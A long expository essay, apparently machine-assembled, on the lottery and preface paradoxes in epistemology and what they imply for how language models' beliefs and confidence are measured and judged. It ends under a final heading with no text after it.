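# Rational inconsistency in belief: the lottery and preface paradoxes and what they imply for language models

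## Belief, degrees of belief and two standards of coherence

The lottery paradox and the preface paradox are arguments in epistemology, the study of knowledge and belief. Each describes a person who has good reason for each of many beliefs that cannot all be true. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1960s about whether such a person has made a mistake. The same question now applies to language models, which answer a great many questions and will estimate how often they are wrong when asked.

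Suppose a careful assistant, either a person or a language model, answers 500 factual questions, checks each answer and stands by it. A user then asks how accurate the whole batch is. The assistant replies that some of the answers are surely wrong, because it gets about 99% of such questions right.

The answers and the remark about them make 501 claims that cannot all be true, because if every answer is right, the remark is wrong. Yet the assistant may not be at fault, since it is hard to say what it should take back. If it dropped the remark, it would be presenting the whole batch as correct, despite its record of errors. Withdrawing the answers would discard about 495 correct ones to remove about five wrong ones, since nobody knows which five are wrong.

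### Outright belief and consistency

To believe something outright, also called full belief, is to take it to be true. Outright belief does not come in degrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, a person believes a proposition, disbelieves it (believes its negation) or suspends judgement. A proposition is what a sentence claims about the world, so "Anna is taller than Ben" and "Ben is shorter than Anna" express the same proposition.

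A set of beliefs is consistent if all of them could be true together. Suppose someone believes that a shelf holds ten books, that at least six are novels and that at least three are not. These beliefs are consistent, because the shelf could hold seven novels and three cookbooks. If the third belief were instead that at least five are not novels, the set would be inconsistent, because the last two beliefs together would require at least eleven books. Yet any two of the three beliefs could be true together. The last two, for example, would be true of a shelf with six novels and five other books. Checking the beliefs in pairs would therefore miss the inconsistency, just as it would miss the one in the assistant's 501 claims.

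A proposition p entails a proposition q if q is true in every possible case in which p is true. For example, "exactly six are novels" entails "at least five are novels". Closure under conjunction is the principle that anyone who rationally believes p and rationally believes q may rationally believe "p and q". A traveller who believes that her flight lands at ten and that the drive home takes two hours may believe both together and expect to be home at noon. The principle fails if, in even one case, each belief is rational but the conjunction is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives a stronger version, in which anyone who should believe p and should believe q should believe "p and q".

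Closure makes inconsistency dangerous because it allows inconsistent beliefs to be combined into a single contradictory belief. Applied twice to the bad beliefs about the shelf, it licenses the belief that the ten books include at least six novels and at least five that are not novels, which is arithmetically impossible. Applied 500 times to the assistant's claims, it licenses the belief that every answer is right and some answer is wrong. Someone who rejects closure can hold all 501 beliefs and still refuse to believe their conjunction. Much of the debate about the paradoxes is over whether this refusal is reasonable or just avoids the problem.

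### Credences and the probability axioms

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1. A person who is fairly sure it will rain tomorrow might have a credence of 0.7 that it will. A credence differs from a belief about chances. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Language Models Rational?* that someone with credence 0.99 that Paris is in France believes it very strongly, but does not thereby believe anything about the chance that Paris is in France.

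Consistency has no direct application to credences, since a credence of 0.7 is neither true nor false. The standard for them is credal coherence: credences are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability. Writing cr(p) for the credence in p, the axioms are:

- cr(p) is at least 0 for every p;
- cr(p) = 1 if p is true in every possible case;
- cr(p or q) = cr(p) + cr(q) if p and q cannot both be true.

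It follows that a person's credences in p and in not-p must sum to 1, and that their credence in p must not exceed their credence in anything p entails. Credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.3 in no rain are coherent, but credences of 0.9 and 0.6 are not, because they sum to 1.5.

One traditional argument for why this matters uses bets. If the person with credences of 0.9 and 0.6 treats them as fair prices, she will pay 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it does not. She has spent $1.50 and will collect exactly $1 whether or not it rains. Philosophers call a set of bets a Dutch book when each bet is fair by the agent's own credences but together they guarantee a loss. The argument assumes a close link between credence and betting, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives reasons to doubt that link: people avoid fair bets that could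 ruin them, and some bet on an election result they dread as a kind of insurance.

James Joyce's 1998 argument for coherence scores credences by their distance from the truth, counting a truth as 1 and a falsehood as 0, and does not involve money. With squared distances, where lower scores are better, credences of 0.9 in rain and 0.6 in no rain score 0.37 if it rains and 0.97 if it does not. Credences of 0.65 and 0.35 score 0.245 and 0.845. The coherent pair is closer to the truth in both cases, so a person can know that the incoherent pair is worse without checking the weather. Joyce proved that, on suitable measures of distance, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is closer to the truth in every case.

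### Coherent credences with inconsistent beliefs

The assistant passes the test for credences. Suppose it has credence 0.99 in each answer and treats errors as independent. By the probability axioms, its credence that all 500 answers are right must then be 0.99^500, or about 0.007, and its credence that at least one is wrong must be about 0.993. These credences all fit a single probability function, so the assistant is not vulnerable to a Dutch book. It has a credence of at least 0.99 in each of its 501 beliefs, even though those beliefs are jointly inconsistent.

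The credence in the remark depends on whether the errors are independent. If there were a 1 percent chance that every answer in the batch is wrong and a 99 percent chance that none is, the credence in each answer would still be 0.99, but the credence in the remark would fall to 0.01. High credence in each answer therefore does not support the remark by itself, and the assistant also needs some view of how likely its errors are to occur together.

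The example also assumes that one can believe something outright without being certain of it. Some philosophers have denied this and equated belief with credence 1. On their view the paradoxes do not arise. Anyone with coherent credences has consistent beliefs, at least where the number of possible cases is finite, because a conjunction of certainties is itself certain. Roorda (1995) raises three objections. First, people believe outright that Millard Fillmore was the 13th president of the United States, yet they are surer that he either was or was not a president. Second, they would sensibly refuse to risk a million dollars to win one dollar in a bet on his having been the 13th president. Third, under the standard rule for learning from evidence, a claim with credence 1 keeps it whatever evidence comes in, so no belief could be corrected. If these objections hold, belief has to be compatible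 with some doubt. The best-known account of how much is the Lockean thesis, which ties belief to a threshold of credence.

Having a false belief is a different fault from having an inconsistent set of beliefs, and both differ from having incoherent credences. All three can come apart:

| Case | A false belief? | Inconsistent beliefs? | Incoherent credences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, with credence 0.95, and has credence 0.05 that it is not | Yes | No | No |
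| Someone believes that it will rain, with credence 0.9, and has credence 0.6 that it will not | Depends on the weather | No | Yes |
| The assistant with 500 answers and its remark | Yes, at least one | Yes | No |

A belief is false when it doesn't match the world, so finding a false belief takes facts. The other two faults lie in how a person's attitudes fit together, and an observer can find them without knowing the facts. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of the number of stars in the Milky Way. Nobody knows whether it is even or odd, but anyone can check whether a set of opinions allows for its being one or the other. If a set of beliefs is inconsistent, at least one of them must be false, though the inconsistency doesn't show which. The beliefs in a consistent set may all be false.

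### Reading attitudes from a language model

A language model is a program that takes text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Given "New Orleans is in", a good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a very low one to "banana". Developers first train the model on huge quantities of text, adjusting its parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Then people rate its answers, and developers adjust the parameters again to make highly rated kinds of answers more likely. To produce text, the program picks a token at random, weighted by the computed probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The same question can therefore get different answers.

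If a model has anything like beliefs or credences, a researcher can look for them in four places. The simplest is the model's answer. In the running example from *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024), someone asks who directed *Fight Club*, and the model answers "David Fincher". Asking the same question many times gives a rough estimate of the model's credence, so 95 "David Fincher" answers in 100 trials suggest a credence of about 0.95. But the result also depends on the "temperature", a setting the user can change that controls how strongly random sampling favours the most likely tokens. A low temperature will produce near-unanimous answers with no change in the model's parameters.

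A researcher can also ask a model to state a probability. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) contains a question and the model's earlier answer, and instructs the model to choose one of ten labels, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). Researchers often have little alternative because most deployed models do not expose their token probabilities, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes.

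A third possible source of evidence about a model's credences is its token probabilities, where these are available. The researcher enters "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and records the probability of "True" as the next token. Keeling and Street object that this is the probability of a token, whereas a credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, and that inferring one from the other needs an argument.

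Finally, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property, such as whether a sentence is represented as true, from a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output). Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim. A probe can track something other than the property it was trained to read. In earlier work, they tested probes that sorted true from false sentences with over 80 percent accuracy on a set of common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent.

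These readings can disagree. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares stated confidence with probes and with agreement among repeated answers in five small Qwen2.5 models. Stated confidence was almost unrelated to the other two, with a pooled correlation of 0.086. Even among three ways of asking for stated confidence, the highest correlation between any two was 0.247. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) follows one such model through conversations in which the user simply asked again. Stated confidence fell although accuracy stayed flat, and the probability of the answer's tokens often rose on the same turns.

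Larger models seem to do better in this respect. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each of nine models 16 differently worded requests about the same cases, such as whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease. Some requests asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. The researchers inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of its responses and used it to predict the rest. The predictions were good for the most capable models, and a single stated probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive performance of all the other responses combined. The study looked only at what models write, so it doesn't show whether probes and token probabilities would match the same degree of belief.

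If a model answers "yes" while a probe reads "false", one of the two may be measuring something other than belief, so the mismatch does not by itself show that the model's beliefs are inconsistent. Showing inconsistency requires measuring the model's outright beliefs from the same source by the same method, and showing incoherence requires measuring its credences that way.

### Having beliefs and meeting a standard for them

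Whether language models have beliefs is a separate dispute. Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences but judge the evidence inconclusive. Smolin and Wilder show that "belief" is a useful word for predicting what capable models do, but grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still refuse to use the word. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish the question of whether models have beliefs from whether norms of rationality apply to a model's internal states and whether the model meets those norms. For example, a person with contradictory beliefs violates a norm of rationality, while a toaster can't violate one because none applies to it.

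The question from here on is what standard a model's beliefs would have to meet, if it has any or if people treat its answers as expressing some. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text is under no demand to be consistent, since its task is to match its training data and the data contain contradictions. In their view, later training that rewards truthful answers changes this by making truth part of what the model's internal states are for, which makes those states candidates for belief. Since inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true, the demand for consistency then applies, and by Joyce's argument so does the demand for credal coherence.

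That conclusion is more secure for credences than for outright beliefs. For any incoherent set of credences, there is another set that is closer to the truth whatever the facts turn out to be. When beliefs are inconsistent, the argument shows only that at least one is false, which the assistant with 500 answers has already admitted. The assistant aims at the truth in every answer and in that admission, and it is unclear which of them that aim requires it to give up. Herrmann and Levinstein, who make coherence one of four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like, require outright beliefs to be logically consistent "or near enough". A strict version of the condition would exclude the assistant and most careful people.

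## The lottery paradox and whether a high probability is enough for belief

The assistant with 500 answers believes each of them because it is 99 percent sure of each. The lottery paradox, which the American philosopher Henry Kyburg published in 1961, casts doubt on whether being nearly sure of something is enough to believe it. A common version uses a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner.

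### Kyburg's argument

The argument has three premises about rational belief:

- High probability suffices: it is rational to believe any proposition whose probability on one's evidence reaches some threshold t, such as 0.99.
- Closure under conjunction: a person may combine her rational beliefs into a single belief.
- No contradictions: nobody can rationally believe a contradiction.

Suppose Clara knows the rules of the lottery and is waiting for the draw. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, so she may believe that it will lose. The same goes for every other ticket. She may also believe that some ticket will win, because the rules guarantee it. By closure, she may combine her beliefs about tickets 1 and 2, then add ticket 3, and so on until she believes that all 1,000 tickets will lose. If she then adds her belief that some ticket will win, she believes a contradiction. So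 the three premises cannot all be true.

The problem arises well before the last step. The probability that the first k tickets will all lose is 1 − k/1,000, so it falls from 0.99 for the first ten tickets to 0.5 for the first 500 and 0.001 for the first 999. Once Clara believes that the first 999 will lose, she may conclude that ticket 1,000 will win, although she has no reason to favour it over any other.

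Raising the threshold to a higher value below 1 doesn't avoid the paradox, because a larger lottery recreates it. Kyburg (2013) points out in *Probabilistic Acceptance* that a threshold of 1 − ε leads to the same problem in a lottery of 1/ε tickets, rounded up to a whole number. For a threshold of 0.999999, that means a million tickets. A threshold of exactly 1 would avoid the problem, but it is open to Roorda's objections to equating belief with certainty.

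### Giving up closure

Kyburg kept the other two premises and dropped closure. On his view, Clara may believe of each ticket that it will lose and also believe that one will win, as long as she does not combine all these beliefs into a single belief. She will be wrong about one of the 1,000 tickets.

A contradiction, such as that it is and is not raining, has probability 0, so it can never reach the threshold for belief. Kyburg thinks beliefs that conflict only as a group are a normal part of science. For each measurement, a scientist can be sure that it is accurate to within three standard deviations, while being just as sure that at least one in a thousand or so is not. Often she can't identify a particular measurement to reject.

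Someone who drops closure can still combine some beliefs. If k beliefs each have a probability of at least 1 − ε, their conjunction has a probability of at least 1 − kε, so two beliefs at 0.99 give a conjunction of at least 0.98. Kyburg relates this drop in probability to the stakes, because he takes accepting a proposition to mean treating it as true in some range of decisions. Someone may accept a claim with probability 0.99 when the ratio of possible loss to possible gain is between 1:100 and 100:1. For the conjunction of two such claims, the range shrinks to between 1:50 and 50:1.

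John Pollock, another American philosopher, objected in *The Paradox of the Preface* (1986) that Kyburg's position leaves deduction with no significant role in forming beliefs. In *The Epistemic Virtues of Consistency* (1996), Sharon Ryan defends closure with an example. A person at an airport believes that she is in an airport, that she sees a plane taking off, that she hears a loud noise, that the noise is probably a plane and that it is probably not a giant snoring. Combining these beliefs doesn't seem to weaken their support. But she has only five beliefs, which support one another, while Clara has 1,000, and each ticket's losing makes the others slightly more likely to win.

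Thomas Kroedel takes a middle position, on which a high probability permits a belief but does not require it. Kiesewetter (2019) examines this proposal in *Can the lottery paradox be solved by identifying epistemic justification*. Being permitted to do each of several things does not always mean being permitted to do them all. For example, a guest may be allowed to take either of the last two slices of cake but not both. Similarly, Clara may believe of any one ticket that it will lose, but it does not follow that she may believe this of all of them at once. Some philosophers still defend inconsistent beliefs, including Littlejohn (2024), who argues that, on at least one important notion of belief, a person can rationally hold beliefs that she knows entail a contradiction.

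According to Igor Douven's introduction to *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, most philosophers came to think that closure was too important to give up, and instead questioned the premise that a high probability is enough for belief.

### Two tickets with the same odds

If high probability is enough for belief, two beliefs with the same probability should be equally acceptable. Martin Smith's *What Else Justification Could Be* (2010) describes a case where this seems wrong. Bob holds one of 100 tickets in a community lottery and one of a million tickets in a national lottery. Both draws have taken place. Bob watched the community draw on television and heard the announcer read out someone else's number, but he has not yet seen the national result.

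Suppose announcers misread the winning number once in 10,000 draws. The chance that Bob won the community lottery despite the broadcast is then about 1/100 × 1/10,000, or one in a million, the same as his chance of having won the national lottery. Yet it seems reasonable for him to say that he lost the community lottery, and premature to say that he lost the national one. He could sensibly throw away his community ticket but not his national ticket. The size of the national prize may explain why he should keep that ticket, but not why he should hold back from saying that he lost.

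### Collective defeat

Pollock agrees that the odds give Bob a prima facie reason to believe that his national ticket lost, but thinks that other reasons defeat it. A prima facie reason supports a belief only if nothing defeats it. For example, if a wall looks red, you have a prima facie reason to believe that it is red, but learning that a red lamp is shining on it defeats that reason.

In the national lottery, the odds support believing that each of the 999,999 tickets other than ticket 7 lost. Since some ticket won, these beliefs together entail that ticket 7 won. Pollock holds that an argument is as strong as its weakest link, so this argument is as strong as the argument that ticket 7 lost. The two arguments cancel out, and the same happens with every other ticket. Pollock calls this collective defeat and concludes that nobody should believe that any particular ticket lost.

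The weakest-link rule, which treats an argument as only as strong as its weakest part, is important here. The probability that the other 999,999 tickets all lost is only one in a million. On Kyburg's view, uncertainty builds up as premises accumulate, so an argument that relies on all those tickets losing would be very weak.

Collective defeat seems to give the right answer about Bob's two tickets. It rules out his belief that he lost the national lottery, along with all the others like it. He can still believe that he lost the community lottery, because that fits with what the announcer said. However, Kevin Korb objected in 1992 that one can turn almost any belief into a lottery, an argument that Doerpmund (2013) sets out in *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning*. Suppose a computer that has nothing to do with the community lottery has picked a random whole number from 1 to 1,000,000.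 Bob could then have lost that lottery in a million ways, one for each number, and each is about as improbable as his having won it. Exactly one of these 1,000,001 possibilities is true, and he has equally good reason to reject each. Under collective defeat, he may not reject any of them, including the possibility that he won, so he can no longer believe that he lost.

Doerpmund replies that if the broadcast already entitles Bob to believe that he lost, he can rule out having won, and only the million ways of losing defeat one another. But he reaches Korb's conclusion with a different argument. In his version, the computer picks from two million numbers. Bob has excellent reason to reject each way of losing. If he rejects all but one, he is left with that one and the possibility that he won, which is twice as probable. Doerpmund argues that, under Pollock's rules, this defeats the belief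 that Bob lost, and that a similar construction defeats any belief short of certainty.

### Ryan on knowing that some ticket will win

Ryan also denies that anyone should believe that a particular ticket will lose. She is answering Richard Foley, who argued that the evidence for such a belief is as strong as the evidence that there is still furniture in the room one has just left. If so, giving up beliefs about lottery tickets would mean giving up most other beliefs too.

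Ryan replies that a ticket holder has evidence against believing that her ticket will lose, because she knows that one ticket will win and cannot tell it apart from her own. People usually have no such reason to doubt their beliefs about their furniture. To make the cases alike, Ryan imagines a couple who learn from a therapist that on one of the next million days, without warning, the husband will throw all the furniture out of the window. On any given day the furniture is very likely to stay where it is, but Ryan thinks the couple should believe only that it will probably stay.

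She thinks that odds are often enough for belief when there is no such evidence on the other side. In her dissertation, *Rational Belief in the Impossible* (1991), she argues that people can rationally hold inconsistent beliefs, but not if they know that the beliefs are inconsistent.

Bob knows that some national ticket won, so by Ryan's reasoning he should not believe that his lost. He has no similar reason to doubt the broadcast. But if one broadcast in 10,000 contains a misreading and the errors are independent, he can be more than 99.99 percent sure that at least one of 100,000 broadcasts was wrong, and he cannot tell which. If that is a reason to doubt each broadcast, he should suspend judgement about all of them. If he has reason to doubt them only when an error is certain, then a tiny chance that the national lottery had no winner would let him believe that his ticket lost.

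### Nelkin on statistical evidence

Dana Nelkin looks at the evidence for each belief separately and argues, in her chapter of Douven's collection, that it is never rational to believe something solely because its statistical probability is high. She supports this by asking what a person would have to change her mind about if the belief turned out to be false. For example, Nelkin had read in the news that the British government had postponed a vote on its Brexit deal. If the vote had gone ahead, she would have had to give up something she had relied on, such as the accuracy of the report. Someone who believes that her lottery ticket will lose, and then wins, has nothing similar to give up, because the odds were what she thought they were.

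According to Nelkin, this shows that the ticket holder's belief had no causal or explanatory connection with the fact that would have made it true. She thinks rational belief requires such a connection, because reasons are meant to guide people towards the truth. She adds that someone who really believed her ticket would lose would have no reason to buy it. People who buy tickets usually believe only that they will probably lose.

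If Bob discovered that he had won the community lottery, he would have to conclude that the announcer had misread the number, whereas discovering that he had won the national lottery would leave him no mistake to correct. This test does not depend on how many broadcasts there are or on whether every lottery has a winner, so it avoids the difficulty with Ryan's account. In the case of the assistant with 500 answers, each answer rests on a check, but the remark that some are wrong may rest only on a success rate. If so, Nelkin's view would allow the assistant to believe only that there are very probably some wrong answers.

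### Smith on errors that call for an explanation

Smith proposes a related account, on which a person may believe something only if, given her evidence, it would need more explanation if it were false than if it were true. He calls this normic support. If Bob won the community lottery despite what he heard, there must be some explanation, such as the announcer misreading the number. But if he won the national lottery, his win needs no special explanation, because some ticket had to win.

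In Smith's other main example, a computer picks its background colour at random, and 999,999 of its million possible values give blue. One person knows these odds but has not seen the screen. Another, Bruce, sees that the screen is blue but doesn't know the odds. Smith thinks that Bruce is more likely to be wrong, since people sometimes hallucinate or misjudge colours in odd lighting. But even if both were equally likely to be wrong, only an error by Bruce would call for an explanation. On Smith's account, Bruce's evidence supports an outright belief that the screen is blue, while the other person should believe only that it is very probably blue.

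Smith makes the idea precise by ranking possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, by how normal they are. Evidence E normally supports P if some world where E and P are both true is more normal than every world where E is true and P is false. What is normal in this sense need not be frequent. If roadworks make a man late every evening, it may still be normal for him to be home by six, because the roadworks explain each late arrival.

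Normic support obeys closure, so if the evidence supports P and supports Q, it also supports "P and Q". Clara never reaches a contradiction, because her evidence does not normically support the belief that any particular ticket will lose. Smith can therefore keep closure without a special rule for lotteries. Some critics accept his emphasis on explanation but not his use of normality. *Normalcy, Understanding and the Problem of Statistical Evidence* (2019) argues that, by Smith's own standards for choosing a theory, his examples favour an account based directly on explanation.

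### Ordinary beliefs that rest on odds

The main problem with these views is that many ordinary beliefs also seem to be based on probabilities. John Hawthorne gives the example of someone who plans to meet a healthy friend next week and takes it for granted that the friend will not die of a heart attack before then. The evidence for this is largely statistical, and some apparently healthy people do die suddenly. If Clara may not believe that her ticket will lose, it is unclear why this person may believe that the friend will be alive next week.

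Smith answers that a healthy person's sudden death would call for an explanation, while a lottery win would not. He says much the same about believing that a refrigerator is still running or that a plane will not crash. He accepts that some everyday beliefs may rest only on odds, and thinks people should say "probably" in those cases.

Smith's answer about the friend leads to a further problem. If closure holds, someone who may believe of each healthy person that he or she will survive the week may also believe that they all will. But if 10,000 people each run an independent one-in-1,000 risk of dying that week, the chance that they all survive is only about one in 22,000. Smith does not find this result clearly disastrous, but because of cases like it he does not commit to closure for rational belief.

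Smith's account also has the opposite problem, because it forbids some beliefs that are almost certainly true. Smith acknowledges in later work that if someone is about to flip 100 fair coins, no sequence of heads and tails would call for more explanation than any other. On his account, then, nobody should believe outright that the coins will not all land heads, even though the chance that they will is about one in 10^30. Many people would also say they know that Sue will not win a 100-ticket lottery every year for fifty years. The chance that she will is one in 10^100, but Smith thinks they do not know that she won't. He blames a common bias against believing that striking patterns can arise by chance, and points out that people do not claim to know that she would lose a single lottery with 10^100 tickets.

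The same cases are a problem for Nelkin's view, because it rules out any belief that rests only on statistics. How serious the problem is depends partly on intuition, and Douven notes that the public often does not share the intuitions philosophers rely on. Anyone who thinks it is rational to believe that 100 coins will not all land heads has a reason to keep the premise that high probability is enough for rational belief and to give up closure, as Kyburg did.

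### Formal conditions that collapse into certainty

Pollock and Ryan both hold that high probability supports a belief unless a further condition defeats it. Douven and Williamson (2006), in *Generalizing the Lottery Paradox*, show that such conditions tend to defeat too many beliefs. As they read Pollock, a belief is defeated if it belongs to a set of highly probable claims that cannot all be true, but could all be true if any one were removed. They take a similar condition from Ryan's paper, on which a belief is defeated if it belongs to a set of claims that are each highly probable, but the probability that all of them are true is not high.

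Bob's belief that he lost the community lottery is highly probable but not certain. For each ticket in a large enough lottery like Clara's, the claim "either Bob won the community lottery or this ticket will lose" is at least as probable as the claim that the ticket will lose, so it is also highly probable. But these claims cannot all be true if Bob lost, because then every ticket in Clara's lottery would have to lose, and one of them is sure to win. Bob's belief therefore belongs to a set of the kind that both conditions exclude. The same argument works against any belief with a probability below 1, so the conditions allow only beliefs that are certain.

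Pollock might reply that his rule applies only to "projectible" properties, roughly those that can be generalised from a sample, and that artificial either-or claims often lack such properties. Douven and Williamson object that he never formally defines projectibility.

They also prove a more general result about formal rules, which are stated using only logic and probability. Suppose there are four equally probable possibilities, A, B, C and D, and a formal rule permits the belief that A, B or C is true, which has a probability of 0.75. Since D has the same probability as the others and no special logical role, the rule must also permit the beliefs "A, B or D", "A, C or D" and "B, C or D". By closure, one may then believe all four claims together. But each possibility is missing from one of the claims, so they cannot all be true. With more possibilities, the same argument works for probabilities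 as close to 1 as one likes. Given closure, a formal rule must therefore either limit belief to certainties or permit belief in a contradiction.

Restricting closure to consistent conjunctions does not help, because the restricted rule permits belief in a particular possibility, however improbable, just as Clara ended up believing that ticket 1,000 would win.

The proof assumes closure, a formal rule and a finite number of equally probable possibilities. Few real situations fit these assumptions. Douven and Williamson reply that the possibilities need only be detailed enough for the questions at hand, and that a good rule should at least work in simple cases. Smith, in *A Generalised Lottery Paradox for Infinite Probability Spaces*, objects that some questions have infinitely many answers and that nothing guarantees the answers are equally probable. He proves a version for cases in which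 one can always divide the possibilities further. For example, one can divide a claim with probability 0.99 into 99 equally probable parts and treat its negation as the hundredth, which gives 100 equally probable possibilities. His version applies only if any belief the rule permits under a fine division of the possibilities is also permitted under a coarser one. Pollock's condition meets this requirement.

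*The Lottery Paradox Generalized?*, a reply to Douven and Williamson, argues that their general result shows less than they claim. It takes the result to describe an important class of beliefs that are not rational, namely beliefs about tickets in lotteries with equal chances. A defender of formal rules could then accept that it is not rational to believe anything uncertain when all the possibilities are equally probable, and look for a rule that permits uncertain beliefs in other cases. Given Smith's version, such a rule would probably have to depend on how finely one divides the possibilities. Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory depends on this division, and it rules out believing that a given ticket will lose when each ticket's winning is a separate possibility.

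Nelkin and Smith avoid the result without a formal rule. Smith could rank D as less normal than A, B and C even if all four were equally probable, and Nelkin could distinguish them by the kind of evidence against each. The result doesn't refute Kyburg's position either, because without closure nobody has to combine the four beliefs.

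## The preface paradox and attempts to show that the author is consistent

Most replies to the lottery paradox deny that Clara should believe that any particular ticket will lose. She gives up little by agreeing, since she can still believe that each ticket will very probably lose. In the preface paradox, carefully researched claims take the place of the tickets, and an author who stopped believing them would lose most of what she believes about her subject.

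### Makinson's argument

The paradox comes from David Makinson's *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965). Academic authors often thank their colleagues and accept responsibility for any errors that remain. Some go further and say that there are errors. In a 1952 textbook, the mathematician R. L. Wilder told readers that his colleagues were not to blame for "the errors and shortcomings to be found herein". Makinson thought that accepting responsibility is usually a social ritual, but that the admission of error is often sincere. His argument has five steps:

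- An author believes each of the statements in her book, s1 to sn.
- Readers and reviewers found errors in her earlier books, among statements she had believed. This gives her good reason to believe that not everything in the new book is true.
- If not everything in the book is true, then at least one of s1 to sn is false. So she believes the negation of "s1 and s2 and ... and sn".
- These n + 1 beliefs cannot all be true, and she knows it.
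- Each of them is nevertheless rational.

Makinson held that the example shows only that each of the author's beliefs is rational, not that the set of them is, though philosophers often cite him for the view that inconsistent beliefs can be rational. He admitted the "perhaps unwelcome" implication that the author must change some of her beliefs to have a rational set, even though there is nothing wrong with any one of them. *The Preface Paradox Dissolved* (Williams, 1987) describes this as a duty to give up what she has a right to keep. Makinson later attributed more of the problem to closure. His *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012) treats the rule for conjoining conclusions as unreliable when the inferences are uncertain.

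Williams (2018) points out in *Once you think you're wrong, you must be right* that the third step has a gap. The author's belief that her book contains an error is compatible with s1 to sn all being true, because the book might contain another statement that she has forgotten. She could close the gap by denying the conjunction of all her statements, but the preface would then have to be longer than the book, and nobody could hold the whole conjunction in mind.

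Williams repairs this by letting the author point at the statements and think "at least one of these is false". In his example, someone preparing for a pub quiz memorises the capitals of 196 countries from an expert's list. She has written the list out many times before and, on checking it, has found at least one mistake. At the quiz she names all 196 capitals and adds that she is sure at least one of these answers is wrong. If her credence in each answer is 0.98 and her errors are independent, her credence in that remark is also about 0.98.

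### How many claims it takes

If an author has credence c in each of n claims and her errors are independent, her credence that the book contains at least one error is 1 − c^n. If c is 0.95, this is 0.949 for 58 claims and 0.952 for 59, so an author with 59 claims is at least as sure that she has made a mistake as she is of any particular claim. If c is 0.99, it takes 459 claims for her credence in an error to reach 0.99.

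| Credence in each claim | Claims needed for equal credence in an error | Expected number of errors | Credence in each claim after learning that there is an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 22 | 2.2 | 0.889 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 3.0 | 0.947 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 4.6 | 0.990 |
| 0.999 | 6,905 | 6.9 | 0.999 |

The last column bears on an objection Christopher New made in 1978. He argued that evidence of an error somewhere in the book counts against every claim in it, because it lowers the probability of each equally. Each probability does fall, but with 59 claims it falls only from 0.950 to 0.947. The effect is large only in very short books. If the book made just two claims, learning that at least one was false would reduce her credence in each from 0.95 to 0.49.

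If errors are correlated, a book may need more claims before its author should be confident that it contains an error. Suppose the 59 claims come from ten independent sources, each of which is wrong about everything with probability 0.05 and otherwise right about everything. The author's credence in each claim is still 0.95, but her credence that the book contains an error is only 0.40. She would need 59 such sources to reach 0.95. Doubt about her own reliability has a similar effect. If she thinks she is equally likely to get 99% or 91% of claims right, she needs 230 claims to reach 0.95.

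If at most one of the book's claims could be false, 19 claims would be enough for the preface to reach a credence of 0.95. Counting the preface, that makes 20 beliefs, the fewest that can be jointly inconsistent when each has that credence.

An author with a long record of errors may not need to work out how those errors are correlated. If each of her last twenty books, all of similar length and subject, turned out to contain a mistake, that record already reflects any correlation.

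### Why the author cannot simply withdraw her claims

Clara's only evidence that a ticket will lose is the odds, whereas a historian has separate evidence for each claim in the body of her book, such as a letter or a parish register. Nelkin and Smith object to beliefs that rest only on odds, so their objections don't apply to these claims. If one of the claims turned out to be false, the historian would have to find out what had gone wrong with her evidence.

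The author's claims also don't count against one another. If Clara learns that 998 tickets other than ticket 1 have lost, the probability that ticket 1 will lose falls from 0.999 to 0.5. But if the author of 59 independent claims learns that 58 of them are true, her credence in the last one stays at 0.95, while her credence that the book contains an error falls from 0.95 to 0.05. She therefore can't use the preface and 58 of her claims to argue that the remaining claim is false, because learning that the 58 are true would remove most of her reason to believe the preface.

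In *Are There Counterexamples to the Consistency Principle?*, Littlejohn (2024) uses the example of a visitors' book to go through the author's other options. Each guest writes down an interesting fact, except the last, who writes that one of the earlier entries is mistaken. Littlejohn thinks it would be dogmatic to reject the last entry, arbitrary to reject only some of the earlier ones, and far too sceptical to believe nothing in the book. It is also too much to expect a rational reader to reject only the false entry, since she can't tell which it is.

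He also gives an argument that does not depend on accepting these descriptions. Suppose you receive 100 letters from trusted relatives, each reporting a different death, and your credence in each report is 0.95. The expected number of false reports is five, yet it seems reasonable to believe each letter and to grieve. Then a reliable source tells you that exactly one letter is wrong. Your credence in each report should rise to 0.99. But if you still believe every letter, your beliefs are now inconsistent, so anyone who requires consistency must say that good news about the letters' accuracy should make you stop believing some or all of them.

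Smith rejects this conclusion because of an example about criminal trials. A hundred people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and the till shows that only one of them paid. A court that knows one of them is innocent should not convict all 100. But the evidence against each person is purely statistical, which is already a reason not to convict. Each letter, by contrast, is testimony about a particular death, so the example gives little reason to doubt the letters.

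### The problem without a threshold for belief

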